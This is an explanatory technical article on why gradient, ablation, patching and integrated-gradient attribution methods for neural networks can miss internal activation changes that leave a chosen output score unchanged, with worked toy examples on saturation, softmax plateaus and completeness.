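# When output-based explanations miss internal changes that leave behaviour unchanged

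## What does an output-based explanation measure?

An output-based explanation of a neural network divides the credit for an output, such as the high probability a language model gives to one word, among the network's inputs or internal parts. Some methods score the words of a prompt, and others score the components that process those words. Both belong to interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do, beyond observing what they output.

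An output-based explanation gives credit only to parts that affected the output. If something inside the network changes a great deal but the output stays the same, the explanation may give that change a score at or near zero. Readers tend to take such a score as a sign that the part did nothing. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), an introduction to these methods for image classifiers, says that a score close to zero "indicates that the feature in question did not influence" the output. That is often true for the output under study, but it does not mean that nothing changed inside the network.

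### From tokens to probabilities

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called its embedding. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which many papers call an MLP, works on one token position at a time. The feed-forward block multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

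Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the whole process as a running sum, the residual stream. Each block takes the current sum as its input ("reads" it) and adds its own result ("writes" to it). No block overwrites the sum, though what a block adds may be the negative of something already there. At the last token position the result is

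final vector = embedding + all attention outputs + all feed-forward outputs.

The numbers a network computes at any internal point, for a given input, are its activations. One more matrix, the unembedding, turns the final vector into a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These raw scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p(w) = exp z(w) / Σ exp z(v),

where z(w) is the logit of token w and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The model draws the next token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs again.

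The final vector is a sum, and the unembedding is linear apart from a rescaling step, so each block adds a separate amount to every logit. This amount is the block's direct effect. Its total effect also includes how its output affects the logits by changing what later blocks compute.

Computing probabilities from activations also discards information. For example, adding 1 to every logit leaves every probability unchanged. The feed-forward blocks discard more. In GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model used heavily in this research, each block computes 3,072 activations, which a matrix then maps to 768 numbers. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) point out in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this matrix must send at least 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of the activation space, to zero. A change confined to those dimensions does not affect the block's output.

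### Scores, baselines and interventions

A language model outputs a probability for each of tens of thousands of tokens, but an output-based explanation accounts for a single number, the output score F(x) for an input x. Suppose a prompt says that Mary and John went to a shop and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to". GPT-2 Small completes it with "Mary". The output score could be the probability of "Mary", the logarithm of that probability, the logit of "Mary", or the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". On prompts like this one, Makelov and colleagues report an average logit difference of about 3.5, which makes the right name about 33 times as likely as the wrong one.

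The choice of output score can change which components a search finds. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) generally favours the logit difference, because blocks add to logits. A component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Scores that record only which token ranks first miss any change that leaves the top token the same. GPT-2 Small has two known attention heads that push against the correct name in the Mary-and-John task. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023), the search flagged one of them when it used probability as the score, and both when it used the logit difference with the prompts altered in the same way.

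The simplest tool is the gradient, ∂F/∂h, the rate at which the score F changes as h, an input or an activation, increases by a tiny amount. The gradient only describes how F behaves near the current value of h, so many methods instead measure against a reference point, the baseline x′. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define an attribution as a list of numbers (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the contribution of the i-th input to F(x) relative to x′. They use a baseline because blaming a cause means comparing what happens with and without it. For images, their baseline is an all-black picture. Their method, integrated gradients, accumulates gradients along the straight line from x′ to x, and its attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

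The baseline also determines what can count as a change. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes a medical model and a patient whose blood sugar reads zero, which would be fatal. If the baseline is all zeros, the reading equals the baseline value, so integrated gradients gives it zero attribution.

Another family of methods intervenes on the network. Ablation replaces a component's activation h with zero, or with an average, and records the difference F(x | h ← 0) − F(x). Activation patching uses a value from another input instead, and records F(x | h ← h(x′)) − F(x). It takes three runs:

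1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in" and record the output.
3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt again, with one component's activation replaced by the stored one.

If the third run outputs "Paris" and the second doesn't, the component carries something that matters for the answer. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) averages this effect over many pairs of prompts and takes its absolute value to get one figure per component.

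Patching, unlike ablation, tests only the effect of what differs between the two prompts. A component that responds only to the text being in English has the same activation on both, so patching it has no effect, even if zero-ablating it would badly damage the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest patching from an Italian version of the prompt to find such a component.

Two further tools, probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs), analyse a model's activations instead of its output. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from the activations, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative. An SAE learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few of them, plus an error. Each direction is called an SAE latent, and many latents match a recognisable concept. Both tools can detect an internal change that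 has no effect on the output, but they cannot establish whether a change they detect matters for the output. Ferrando and colleagues stress that a probe's high accuracy is evidence that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

### Large change, same score

A change Δ to the activations h at some layer is output-preserving if Δ is large but F(h + Δ) stays close to F(h) on the inputs examined.

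A toy network that Makelov and colleagues built for a related purpose shows how easily this can happen. It takes a number x, computes three hidden activations (x, 0, x), and outputs 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃, which equals x. If the input is 1, the activations are (1, 0, 1), and setting h₁ to 1,000 leaves the output at 1. The gradient with respect to h₁ is zero, and ablating or patching h₁ has no effect. These results are correct, because the output doesn't depend on h₁. But the intervention made h₁ a thousand times larger, and in normal operation h₁ equals the input, so a probe would recover the input from it without error. Patching h₂ also has no effect, because its activation is 0 on every input and there is never a difference to patch in, but the gradient with respect to h₂ is 2.

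The nearest formal relative of this definition is the "behavioral null-space" of Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. With ψ for the rest of the network and X for a set of activation vectors, it contains every v for which

ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for all x in X.

A null change must leave the whole output exactly the same, whereas an output-preserving change only has to keep one chosen score nearly the same. Whether a change meets either definition depends on the inputs in the set. A change can be null on every example tested and still alter the output in some other context. Grant and colleagues note that ruling this out would require checking all possible contexts, which nobody can do.

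There is no agreed threshold for a "large" change in activations, but a sensible yardstick is how much they vary anyway. Grant and colleagues compare the distance between altered and natural activations with the distance among natural activations. A large change is a reason to look closer, but it does not by itself show that the network is computing something different. For example, in a purely linear network that computes xW₁W₂, inserting a rotation O and its inverse gives xW₁·O·O⁻¹·W₂. The hidden activations may all change, but the output is identical for every input because the network is doing the same computation in different coordinates.

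### A change between what and what?

Talk of an internal "change" can refer to three different comparisons, and a result about one does not carry over to the others.

The simplest comparison runs one model on two inputs. The weights stay fixed, and the activations differ because the text differs. Attribution relative to a baseline input works this way. If both inputs are ordinary text, the model produces both sets of activations without anyone editing them.

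An intervention compares the same model on the same input before and after someone alters an activation. The altered state may be one that no input would produce. Makelov and colleagues patched a feed-forward block in GPT-2 Small during the Mary-and-John task, aiming to make the model favour the wrong name. Patching the whole block moved the logit difference 8% the wrong way, but patching a single direction within the block cut it by 46.7%. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) interprets the larger figure as an effect the network does not produce on its own, so interventions can create an influence as well as miss one.

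The third comparison is between two models with different weights on the same inputs, typically a model before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. Researchers call this model diffing. For instance, in *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) gave base and fine-tuned models matching inputs and searched the paired activations for directions that fine-tuning had changed. They tested ten fine-tuned models, including some with implanted false facts. An attribution computed inside either model explains that model's own output, but not the difference between the two models. If both give the same output on every input, there is no output difference to explain, even if fine-tuning changed the activations.

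### Four meanings of "same behaviour"

The phrase "the output stayed the same" is equally imprecise. In the strictest sense, it means that every token has the same probability as before. The usual measure of the difference between two distributions P and Q is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ P(w) log[P(w)/Q(w)], which is zero only when they match.

In a weaker sense, behaviour is unchanged if the most likely token stays the same. The patch that cut the logit difference by 46.7% made GPT-2 Small prefer the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases. At the average logit difference, a cut of that size lowers the odds in favour of the right name from about 33 to 1 to between 6 and 7 to 1, a change that the top token alone would not show.

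Whether the sampled text stays the same depends partly on chance. Suppose a change lowers one token's probability from 0.60 to 0.55 and raises its only rival's from 0.40 to 0.45. Most random draws select the same token before and after, so the text is usually identical even though the probabilities changed. An unchanged model can also write two different answers to the same prompt.

Matching test scores are the weakest form of unchanged behaviour. Two models that each get 80 questions out of 100 right can differ on as many as 40 of them. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), a study of models compressed to save memory, counts the answers that flip from right to wrong or wrong to right, because accuracy alone hides them. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) treats disagreement on individual questions at unchanged accuracy as a known result. A test also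 covers only what its designers thought to check, as Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*.

If an internal change leaves all of a model's output probabilities the same, its top token also stays the same and, given the same random draws, so do its text and the mark that text receives. But the top token, the text or the mark can stay the same while the probabilities change. An output score, such as the difference between the logits of "Mary" and "John", captures even less of the output. If both logits fall by 10, the difference stays the same, but the model will probably write a word other than these two. "Output-preserving" therefore has a definite meaning only once the score and the inputs are specified.

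With both fixed, a large internal change can leave the score unchanged in four main ways. More than one can apply at once.

| Cause | What happens |
|---|---|
| Saturation | The score has levelled off, so pushing the activation further hardly moves it. |
| Cancellation | The change raises the score by one route and lowers it by another, in roughly equal amounts. |
| Redundancy | Another part of the network supplies the same signal, or starts to, when the first part changes. |
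| Directions nothing downstream reads | Later computations multiply the changed part of the activation by zero. |

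## Why does the score fall to zero when the output has levelled off?

A gradient measures the slope of the output at a single point. If the output has already levelled off, the slope there is zero, even with respect to the input that raised it. This is called saturation, and two very small networks can show how it works.

### One input

Sundararajan and colleagues use a network with one input and one nonlinear unit:

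f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

ReLU is a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Take a baseline of 0 and an input of 2:

- At x = 0, ReLU(1) = 1, so f = 0.
- At x = 1, ReLU(0) = 0, so f = 1.
- At x = 2, ReLU(−1) = 0, so f is still 1.

The function equals x below 1, where its slope is 1, and is constant above 1. Moving x from the baseline to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so a gradient-based explanation gives x a score of zero. Multiplying the gradient by the input, a common refinement, doesn't change this, because 2 × 0 is also zero.

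This result violates a condition that Sundararajan and colleagues call Sensitivity(a). If an input and its baseline differ in exactly one feature, and the network's outputs for them differ, that feature must receive a non-zero attribution. Ablation satisfies this condition, since setting x to 0 lowers the output by 1. Integrated gradients also satisfies it, because its path from the baseline includes the stretch below 1, where the slope is 1.

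Suppose the baseline is 2 and the input is 1,000. The output is 1 in both cases, so Sensitivity(a) does not require a nonzero attribution. The gradient and the effect of resetting x to its baseline are both zero, which is correct because the output did not change. A better attribution method can fix the wrong zero at x = 2 with baseline 0, but no method that only divides up a difference in f can reveal the move from 2 to 1,000, because f is the same at both points.

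### Two inputs

Ablation has its own blind spot, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrate with a network that computes

y = min(1, i₁ + i₂).

At i₁ = i₂ = 1 the sum is 2, twice what the output needs. A small change to either input leaves the sum above 1, so both gradients are zero. Ablation gives the following results:

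| Inputs set to 0 | Output y | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | min(1, 2) = 1 | – |
| i₁ only | min(1, 1) = 1 | 0 |
| i₂ only | min(1, 1) = 1 | 0 |
| Both | min(1, 0) = 0 | 1 |

Someone who tests the inputs one at a time would conclude that neither matters, although together they account for the whole output. This result does not violate Sensitivity(a), which covers only changes to a single feature. Removing one input leaves the output at 1, and removing both changes two features.

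As the two inputs rise from 0.5 to 1, their ablation scores fall gradually to zero. At 0.5 each, removing either one lowers y by 0.5, and the two drops add up to the full output. At 0.8 each, removing either one lowers y by only 0.2. At 1 each, removing either one leaves y unchanged.

The result also depends on the direction of the test. If i₁ and i₂ both start at 0, switching on either one raises y from 0 to 1, so each input gets full credit. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same asymmetry for an OR gate, a circuit in which either of two components is enough. Patching activations from an altered prompt into the normal run finds neither component, while patching normal activations into the altered run finds both. For an AND gate, which needs both components, the results reverse. In the two-input network, though, full credit for each input adds up to 2, while the output rises by only 1.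 DeepLIFT, proposed by Shrikumar and colleagues, and integrated gradients both assign 0.5 to each input instead.

### Why probabilities flatten

Softmax, the last step in a language model, has a plateau at each end. Let z be the logit of one token and S the sum of the exponentials of all the other logits. The token's probability is

p = eᶻ / (eᶻ + S).

Differentiating with respect to z gives

dp/dz = eᶻS / (eᶻ + S)² = [eᶻ / (eᶻ + S)] × [S / (eᶻ + S)] = p(1 − p).

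By the chain rule, the factor p(1 − p) multiplies every gradient that reaches the probability through the token's own logit. It peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5 and approaches zero as p approaches 0 or 1. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) derives the same factor for image classifiers. Gradients that pass through a rival token's logit also shrink toward zero at these extremes. Their factor is −p times the rival's probability, which is at most 1 − p, so the factor's magnitude never exceeds p(1 − p).

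With only two tokens, p depends on nothing but the gap between their logits:

| Logit gap | Probability p | Slope of p | Log-probability ln p | Slope of ln p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 | −10.00 | 0.99995 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0066 | −0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | −0.000045 | 0.000045 |
| 20 | 0.999999998 | 0.000000002 | −0.000000002 | 0.000000002 |

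Raising the logit gap from 0 to 10 adds almost 0.5 to the probability, but the same increase from 10 to 20 adds less than 0.00005. In 32-bit arithmetic, the probability at a gap of 20 rounds to exactly 1, so increasing the gap further doesn't change the stored number.

The same thing happens at realistic values. *Distilled Circuits* (2025) reports that GPT-2 has an average logit difference of 6.12 when continuing number sequences. Ablating everything outside the circuit that the study identified cut that difference by 19%, to about 4.96. If the right and wrong answers were the only two tokens, the right one's probability would fall by only half a percentage point, from 99.8% to 99.3%.

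Attributions that must add up to a change in probability shrink for the same reason. In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) consider a probability whose logit is x₁ + x₂, with both inputs at 0 in the baseline. The baseline probability is 0.5, so the attributions can total at most 0.5. When x₁ = 100 and x₂ = 0, x₁ is assigned the full 0.5. When both are 100, each is assigned 0.25. x₁ contributes 100 to the logit in both cases, but its score is half as large in the second. They recommend attributing the logit instead.

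The plateau near zero explains why Zhang and Nanda missed one of the two heads that suppress the correct name when they measured effects by probability. They ran the model on an altered prompt, which lowered the original name's probability to 0.03 on average, and then restored one head at a time. Restoring a head that suppresses the name should lower this probability further, but since probability cannot go below zero, the average could fall by at most 0.03. The detection threshold was −0.027, and the missed head scored −0.022. When they replaced all the names in the prompt with unrelated ones, the original name's probability fell to 0.0005. They then found neither head using probability, but still found both using the logit difference.

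### What each output score can miss

The log-probability, ln p, solves the problem only at low probabilities. Its slope with respect to the token's logit is 1 − p, which is close to 1 for an unlikely token and close to 0 for a near-certain one. *Forbidden Facts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) calculates that raising a token's probability from 99% to 99.9999% requires its logit to rise by 9.22, but its log-probability rises by only 0.01. Heimersheim and Nanda show the effect in GPT-2 Medium on a prompt about the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. As they patch successively later layers, the log-probability of the right answer flattens after layer 17, around the point where that answer becomes the model's top prediction.

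The raw logit has no such ceiling, but it has no fixed zero either. Adding a constant c to every logit multiplies every exponential by eᶜ, and this factor cancels:

eᶻ⁺ᶜ / (eᶻ⁺ᶜ + eᶜS) = eᶻ / (eᶻ + S).

A component that adds 5 to every logit scores 5 but has no effect on the output. Shrikumar and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the average contribution across all tokens. This removes the false credit but does little to fix the opposite error, where a component gets too little credit for helping the right answer by suppressing a rival. Lowering one rival's logit by 5 in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens moves the average by only 0.0001, so the corrected score barely changes.

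The logit difference equals ln(p₁/p₂), the logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities. It rises when the chosen rival is suppressed, keeps growing after p₁ has levelled off, and does not change when the same amount is added to every logit. Zhang and Nanda favour it partly because it excludes effects that all names share. An attention head that raises every name equally may matter for producing a name, but it does not help to choose between Mary and John, so it does not affect the logit difference.

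The logit difference can also make a damaging patch look like a partial recovery. Suppose the normal prompt gives +3.5 and the altered prompt gives −3.5. If a patch damages the model so badly that both names get the same logit, the difference is 0. On the usual scale, where −3.5 counts as 0% recovered and +3.5 as 100%, that patch scores 50%. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this kind of false positive and advise checking the two logits separately.

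Wang and colleagues use a fifth score, the log-odds ln[p/(1 − p)], which equals z − ln S. They prove that adding c to one logit raises that token's log-odds by exactly c, whatever the starting probability. Log-odds compare the token with all its rivals, so they reflect a sharp rise in a third word's logit, which the logit difference misses. The drawback is that they also respond to changes unrelated to the choice between Mary and John.

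A vocabulary of three tokens is enough to make the scores disagree. Let the logits be 2 for "Mary", 0 for "John" and 0 for "the", which gives "Mary" a probability of 0.79. Each entry below is the change in a score for "Mary":

| Change to the logits | Probability | Log-probability | Raw logit | Logit difference | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 5 to all three | 0 | 0 | +5 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower "John" by 5 | +0.09 | +0.11 | 0 | +5 | +0.69 |
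| Raise "the" by 5 | −0.74 | −2.82 | 0 | 0 | −4.31 |
| Raise "Mary" from 12 to 22 | +0.00001 | +0.00001 | +10 | +10 | +10 |

Raising the logit of "the" by 5 makes it by far the most likely next word, but changes neither the logit of "Mary" nor the logit difference.

### What studies of patching recommend

Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference and advise against probability. The choice also affected results beyond the two opposing heads. In GPT-2 XL, they measured where feed-forward blocks contribute to recalling a fact about a subject, such as a landmark. The total effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times the effect at its middle tokens when they used probability as the score, but 1.22 times when they used the logit difference on the same altered prompts. A researcher using probability would therefore see much stronger evidence that the model does this work at the last token.

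Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several scores, since each takes little extra computation once the model has run, and relying most on the logit difference when the scores disagree. They are more open to using accuracy when the aim is to confirm a circuit that researchers have already proposed, because the test may then be whether the model still answers correctly. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions, reports both logits and probabilities. Logits reveal components that suppress an answer, and comparing them with probabilities helps to separate changes specific to the answer tokens from shifts across the whole vocabulary.

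Practice in 2026 mostly follows this advice. *Beyond Patching* (2026) calls the gap in logit difference between normal and altered prompts the "canonical" measure of signal size for tasks like the Mary-and-John one. But Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, still use probability. They study whether a model chooses a singular or plural verb, and score it by the total probability of one group of verbs minus that of the other. Many verbs can be correct here, so there is no single pair of tokens to compare. This score flattens once nearly all the probability is on one group.

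The choice of score does not always change the result. *Weight Patching* (2026) compared KL divergence with a score based on an internal vector, using Llama-3.1-8B on an instruction-following task. The two scores produced nearly identical maps of important components. The comparison covered only one task and was made by eye, but it fits Heimersheim and Nanda's view that agreement between scores strengthens a finding.

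KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary, and Zhang and Nanda consider it a reasonable alternative, but it also saturates because it compares probabilities. For two tokens, the divergence between the distributions at logit gaps of 10 and 20 is only about 0.0004. Much smaller values are also hard to compute accurately. If two distributions differ by a small relative amount δ, their KL divergence is roughly proportional to δ², and standard formulas calculate it by subtracting much larger numbers that nearly cancel.

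In *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured these errors in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. They ablated the connections inside GPT-2 models one at a time and compared each KL score with a more precise calculation. They counted a score as wrong if it was negative, which is mathematically impossible, or off by more than 10%. At the default precision, 19% of the scores were wrong for GPT-2 Small on the Mary-and-John task, 46% for the same model on a number-comparison task, and 59% for the larger GPT-2 Medium on the Mary-and-John task.

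These errors affected scores below about one millionth, and the 1,000 highest-scoring connections stayed the same. But at 16-bit precision, only 38% of the top 1,000 in GPT-2 Medium were correct. Calculating the divergence directly from the logits removed almost all the errors. Anyone looking for internal changes that barely affect the output has to rely on the smallest scores, and a tiny KL value from the standard code may be only rounding error.

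### When the logits are flat too

Using logits instead of probabilities removes the plateau that softmax creates, but y in the two-input network could itself be a logit, and its gradients would still be zero. Plateaus can also arise earlier in a model, including in attention heads, which use softmax to compute their attention weights.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, looked for such plateaus in Inception, an image classifier. They took thirty random photographs and raised the brightness of each from black to its normal level. The probability of the top class levelled off for every image, even those whose final probability was well below 1. For most images, it levelled off at about a fifth of normal brightness. The scores before softmax also levelled off, so softmax was not the only cause.

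The activations in intermediate layers also approached their final values early. When that happens, further brightening changes little inside the network, so a low score does not mean a large change was missed at those layers. In the toy example where x goes from 2 to 1,000, however, the change is large until it reaches the unit that flattens it. A researcher has to measure the activations as well as the output to tell these cases apart.

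Saturation in a trained network also does not always produce scores of exactly zero. One of the photographs showed a camera, which Inception recognised with a probability of 0.994. The pixels with the largest gradients were mostly to the left of the camera and above it. Blacking out those areas raised the probability slightly, to 0.997, so the classification did not need the parts of the picture that the gradient had highlighted.

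Miglani and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale, using the logit of the correct class as the score. They moved from a blank baseline to the full image in small steps, for 2,500 images and three networks. On average, the logit had made 90% of its rise after 28% of the path in one network, 38% in another and 49% in the third. The logit then levelled off because the pixels' effects cancelled in total, but the gradients for individual pixels stayed well above zero. As a result, the pixel attributions from the flat stretch were 1.7 to 2.5 times as large overall as those from the steep stretch before it. They were also noisier and less faithful to the model.

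How common saturation is depends on the network and the data. Shrikumar and colleagues tested how well attribution methods choose which pixels to erase to turn one digit into another on MNIST, a simple set of handwritten digits. Gradient times input did about as well as integrated gradients, and they take this as a sign that saturation is uncommon there. Miglani and colleagues recommend plotting the output score and the gradients along the path from baseline to input to see whether the input lies on a plateau.

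## What does completeness guarantee, and what does it leave out?

DeepLIFT and integrated gradients avoid the false zeros that come from measuring a slope at a single point. Both are also complete, which means their scores add up to the difference between the network's output on the input and its output on the baseline. But if the two outputs are equal, the scores add up to zero, no matter how much has changed inside the network.

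### How DeepLIFT divides a change

DeepLIFT calls its baseline a reference. It runs the network on the reference and on the actual input, and records how much each unit's activation differs between the two runs. If Δt is the difference in the output, the contributions C of the n inputs must satisfy

C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ = Δt.

Shrikumar and colleagues call completeness "summation-to-delta". They divide an input's contribution by the change in that input to get a multiplier, m = C/Δx, which is like a slope measured over the whole change. Multipliers combine as slopes do in the chain rule, where you multiply them along each route through the network and add the results.

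For a linear step, the multiplier is just the weight. For a nonlinear unit with one input, the Rescale rule sets it to the unit's change in output divided by its change in input. The function y = min(1, i₁ + i₂), whose gradients are both zero at (1, 1), shows how this works. A network can compute it in three steps:

s = 1 − i₁ − i₂, h = ReLU(s), y = 1 − h.

With a reference of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), the values are:

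| Quantity | At the reference | At the input | Change | Multiplier for this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | 1 | −1 | −2 | −1 from each input |
| h | 1 | 0 | −1 | (−1)/(−2) = 0.5 |
| y | 0 | 1 | +1 | −1 |

Each input's multiplier is (−1) × 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5. Each input rose by 1, so each contributes 0.5. The gradient of h is zero at the input, but the Rescale rule gives 0.5 because h is lower at the input than at the reference.

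The Rescale rule can still give zero to an input that affects the output. Suppose a network computes min(i₁, i₂) as i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂), and the inputs go from (0, 0) to (3, 2). The output rises from 0 to 2. The rule assigns the whole increase to i₂ and nothing to i₁, although the output would have stayed at 0 if i₁ had stayed at 0. Shrikumar and colleagues added the RevealCancel rule for such cases, which treats positive and negative contributions separately. The contributions add up to 2 under both rules, so checking the total would not reveal the problem.

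### Integrated gradients

Along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, integrated gradients gives the i-th input a score of

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ dα, with the gradient taken at x′ + α(x − x′).

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) separates the formula into two factors, the distance the input moved from the baseline and the gradient accumulated along the way. The score is zero if either factor is zero, so an input can move a long way and still score zero.

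Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let g(α) be the output at each point on the line. By the chain rule,

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ.

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′). Integrating the right side gives the sum of the attributions.

On the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both inputs to min(1, i₁ + i₂) equal α, so their sum is 2α. Both gradients are 1 until α reaches 0.5 and zero after that, so each averages 0.5 along the line. Each input moves by 1, so each gets an attribution of 0.5, as with DeepLIFT.

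In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 50 steps were more than enough to come within 5% of the exact value. Completeness makes it possible to check the approximation. For instance, *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), which proposes a variant with a different path, measures its numerical error by comparing the sum of the attributions with the difference in output.

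For the completeness theorem, Sundararajan and colleagues assumed only that F has a gradient almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that this is too weak. Cantor's staircase climbs continuously from 0 to 1 but has zero slope almost everywhere, so the accumulated gradient would be 0 instead of 1. Lerma and Lucas prove completeness for functions whose output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in input, provided the gradient exists at almost every point on the path. ReLU networks meet the first condition but can fail the second. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give the example of max(x₁, x₂) on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The whole line runs along the crease where the two inputs are equal, so there is no gradient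 to integrate.

### The total is fixed, but the shares are not

Completeness guarantees that if the output changed, at least one input has a nonzero score. Sundararajan and colleagues describe it as a sanity check that a method is "somewhat comprehensive in its accounting". They consider it especially useful when the size of the output matters, as in a model that sets insurance premiums.

Completeness does not determine how to divide the change among the inputs. A rule that always attributed the whole change to the first input would be complete but useless. It would also violate Sensitivity(a), because it would attribute nothing to the second input even when only that input had changed. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that completeness implies Sensitivity(a). Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) correct this in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, explaining that the implication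 holds for integrated gradients only because the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ gives zero to every input that did not change.

Even among methods that integrate gradients, the scores depend on the path. Lerma and Lucas illustrate this with F = x₁x₂, which rises from 0 to 1 between (0, 0) and (1, 1). If the path is drawn in a square with x₁ on the horizontal axis, the score of x₁ is the area under the path and the score of x₂ is the area above it. The straight line gives 0.5 to each. Raising x₁ first gives 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂, and raising x₂ first reverses the scores. In all three cases the scores add up to 1, as completeness requires.

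### When the two outputs are equal

Suppose the inputs to min(1, i₁ + i₂) change from (2, 0) to (0, 2). The output is 1 at both ends, but i₁ supplies it at the start and i₂ at the end. Along the straight line between these points, the inputs always sum to 2, so both gradients are zero and integrated gradients assigns zero to both inputs. DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule does the same, because the unit's input s is −1 at both ends and the rule uses the gradient when a unit's input has not changed.

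Another complete method, the Shapley value, does detect the switch. This method, which the popular tool SHAP estimates, changes the inputs one at a time from their baseline values to their final ones and averages each input's effect over every possible order. Lowering i₁ first takes the output from 1 to 0, and raising i₂ then brings it back to 1. In the other order, neither step changes the output. The averages are −0.5 for i₁ and +0.5 for i₂. The zeros from integrated gradients therefore come from its straight path, which never leaves the plateau. However, the number of steps needed to calculate the Shapley value exactly grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

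When (h₁, h₂) changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1) in the function y = h₁ + h₂, the output again stays at 1. Both gradients are always 1, so h₁ gets a score of −1 and h₂ gets +1. The individual scores show the change, but their sum over the layer is zero. Adding their absolute values instead gives 2.

Finally, suppose the output is y = h₁ and h₂ rises from 0 to 1,000. Every method that satisfies the dummy axiom, which Sundararajan and colleagues call Sensitivity(b), gives h₂ a score of zero. The axiom requires zero attribution for any variable that the function does not depend on. The zero is therefore by design, and changing the path or the baseline cannot alter it.

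| Function | Change | Change in output | Integrated gradients | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, i₁ + i₂) | (0, 0) to (1, 1) | +1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| min(i₁, i₂) | (0, 0) to (3, 2) | +2 | 0 and 2 | 1 and 1 |
| min(1, i₁ + i₂) | (2, 0) to (0, 2) | 0 | 0 and 0 | −0.5 and +0.5 |
| h₁ + h₂ | (1, 0) to (0, 1) | 0 | −1 and +1 | −1 and +1 |
| h₁ | (1, 0) to (1, 1,000) | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

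Completeness guarantees that the scores account for the change in the output, but not for changes inside the network. When the outputs are equal, the scores only have to sum to zero, so a list of all zeros always satisfies completeness.

Comparing each state with a third point can sometimes reveal a change that a direct comparison of the two states misses. From a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives the state (2, 0) scores of 1 and 0, and the state (0, 2) scores of 0 and 1, so the two explanations together reveal the switch. They would not reveal a change in a unit that has no effect on the function's output. They would also miss a single input rising from 2 to 1,000 on a plateau, because that input's score would be 1 both times.

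Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn found a similar switch in ResNet-152, an image classifier. They gave it a photograph of two traffic lights, which it classified with a confidence of 0.981, and most of the attribution fell on and around the light on the right. They then ranked the neurons in one layer by how much each contributed to the attribution in that area, and set the top 1% to zero. The confidence rose to 0.996, and the attribution moved to the light on the left. The two maps show the model relying on a different part of the picture, which the confidence alone would not reveal. This is a single photograph, and the researchers caused the switch themselves, but it shows that a trained network can behave like the two-input example.

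### Is there one correct way to divide the change?

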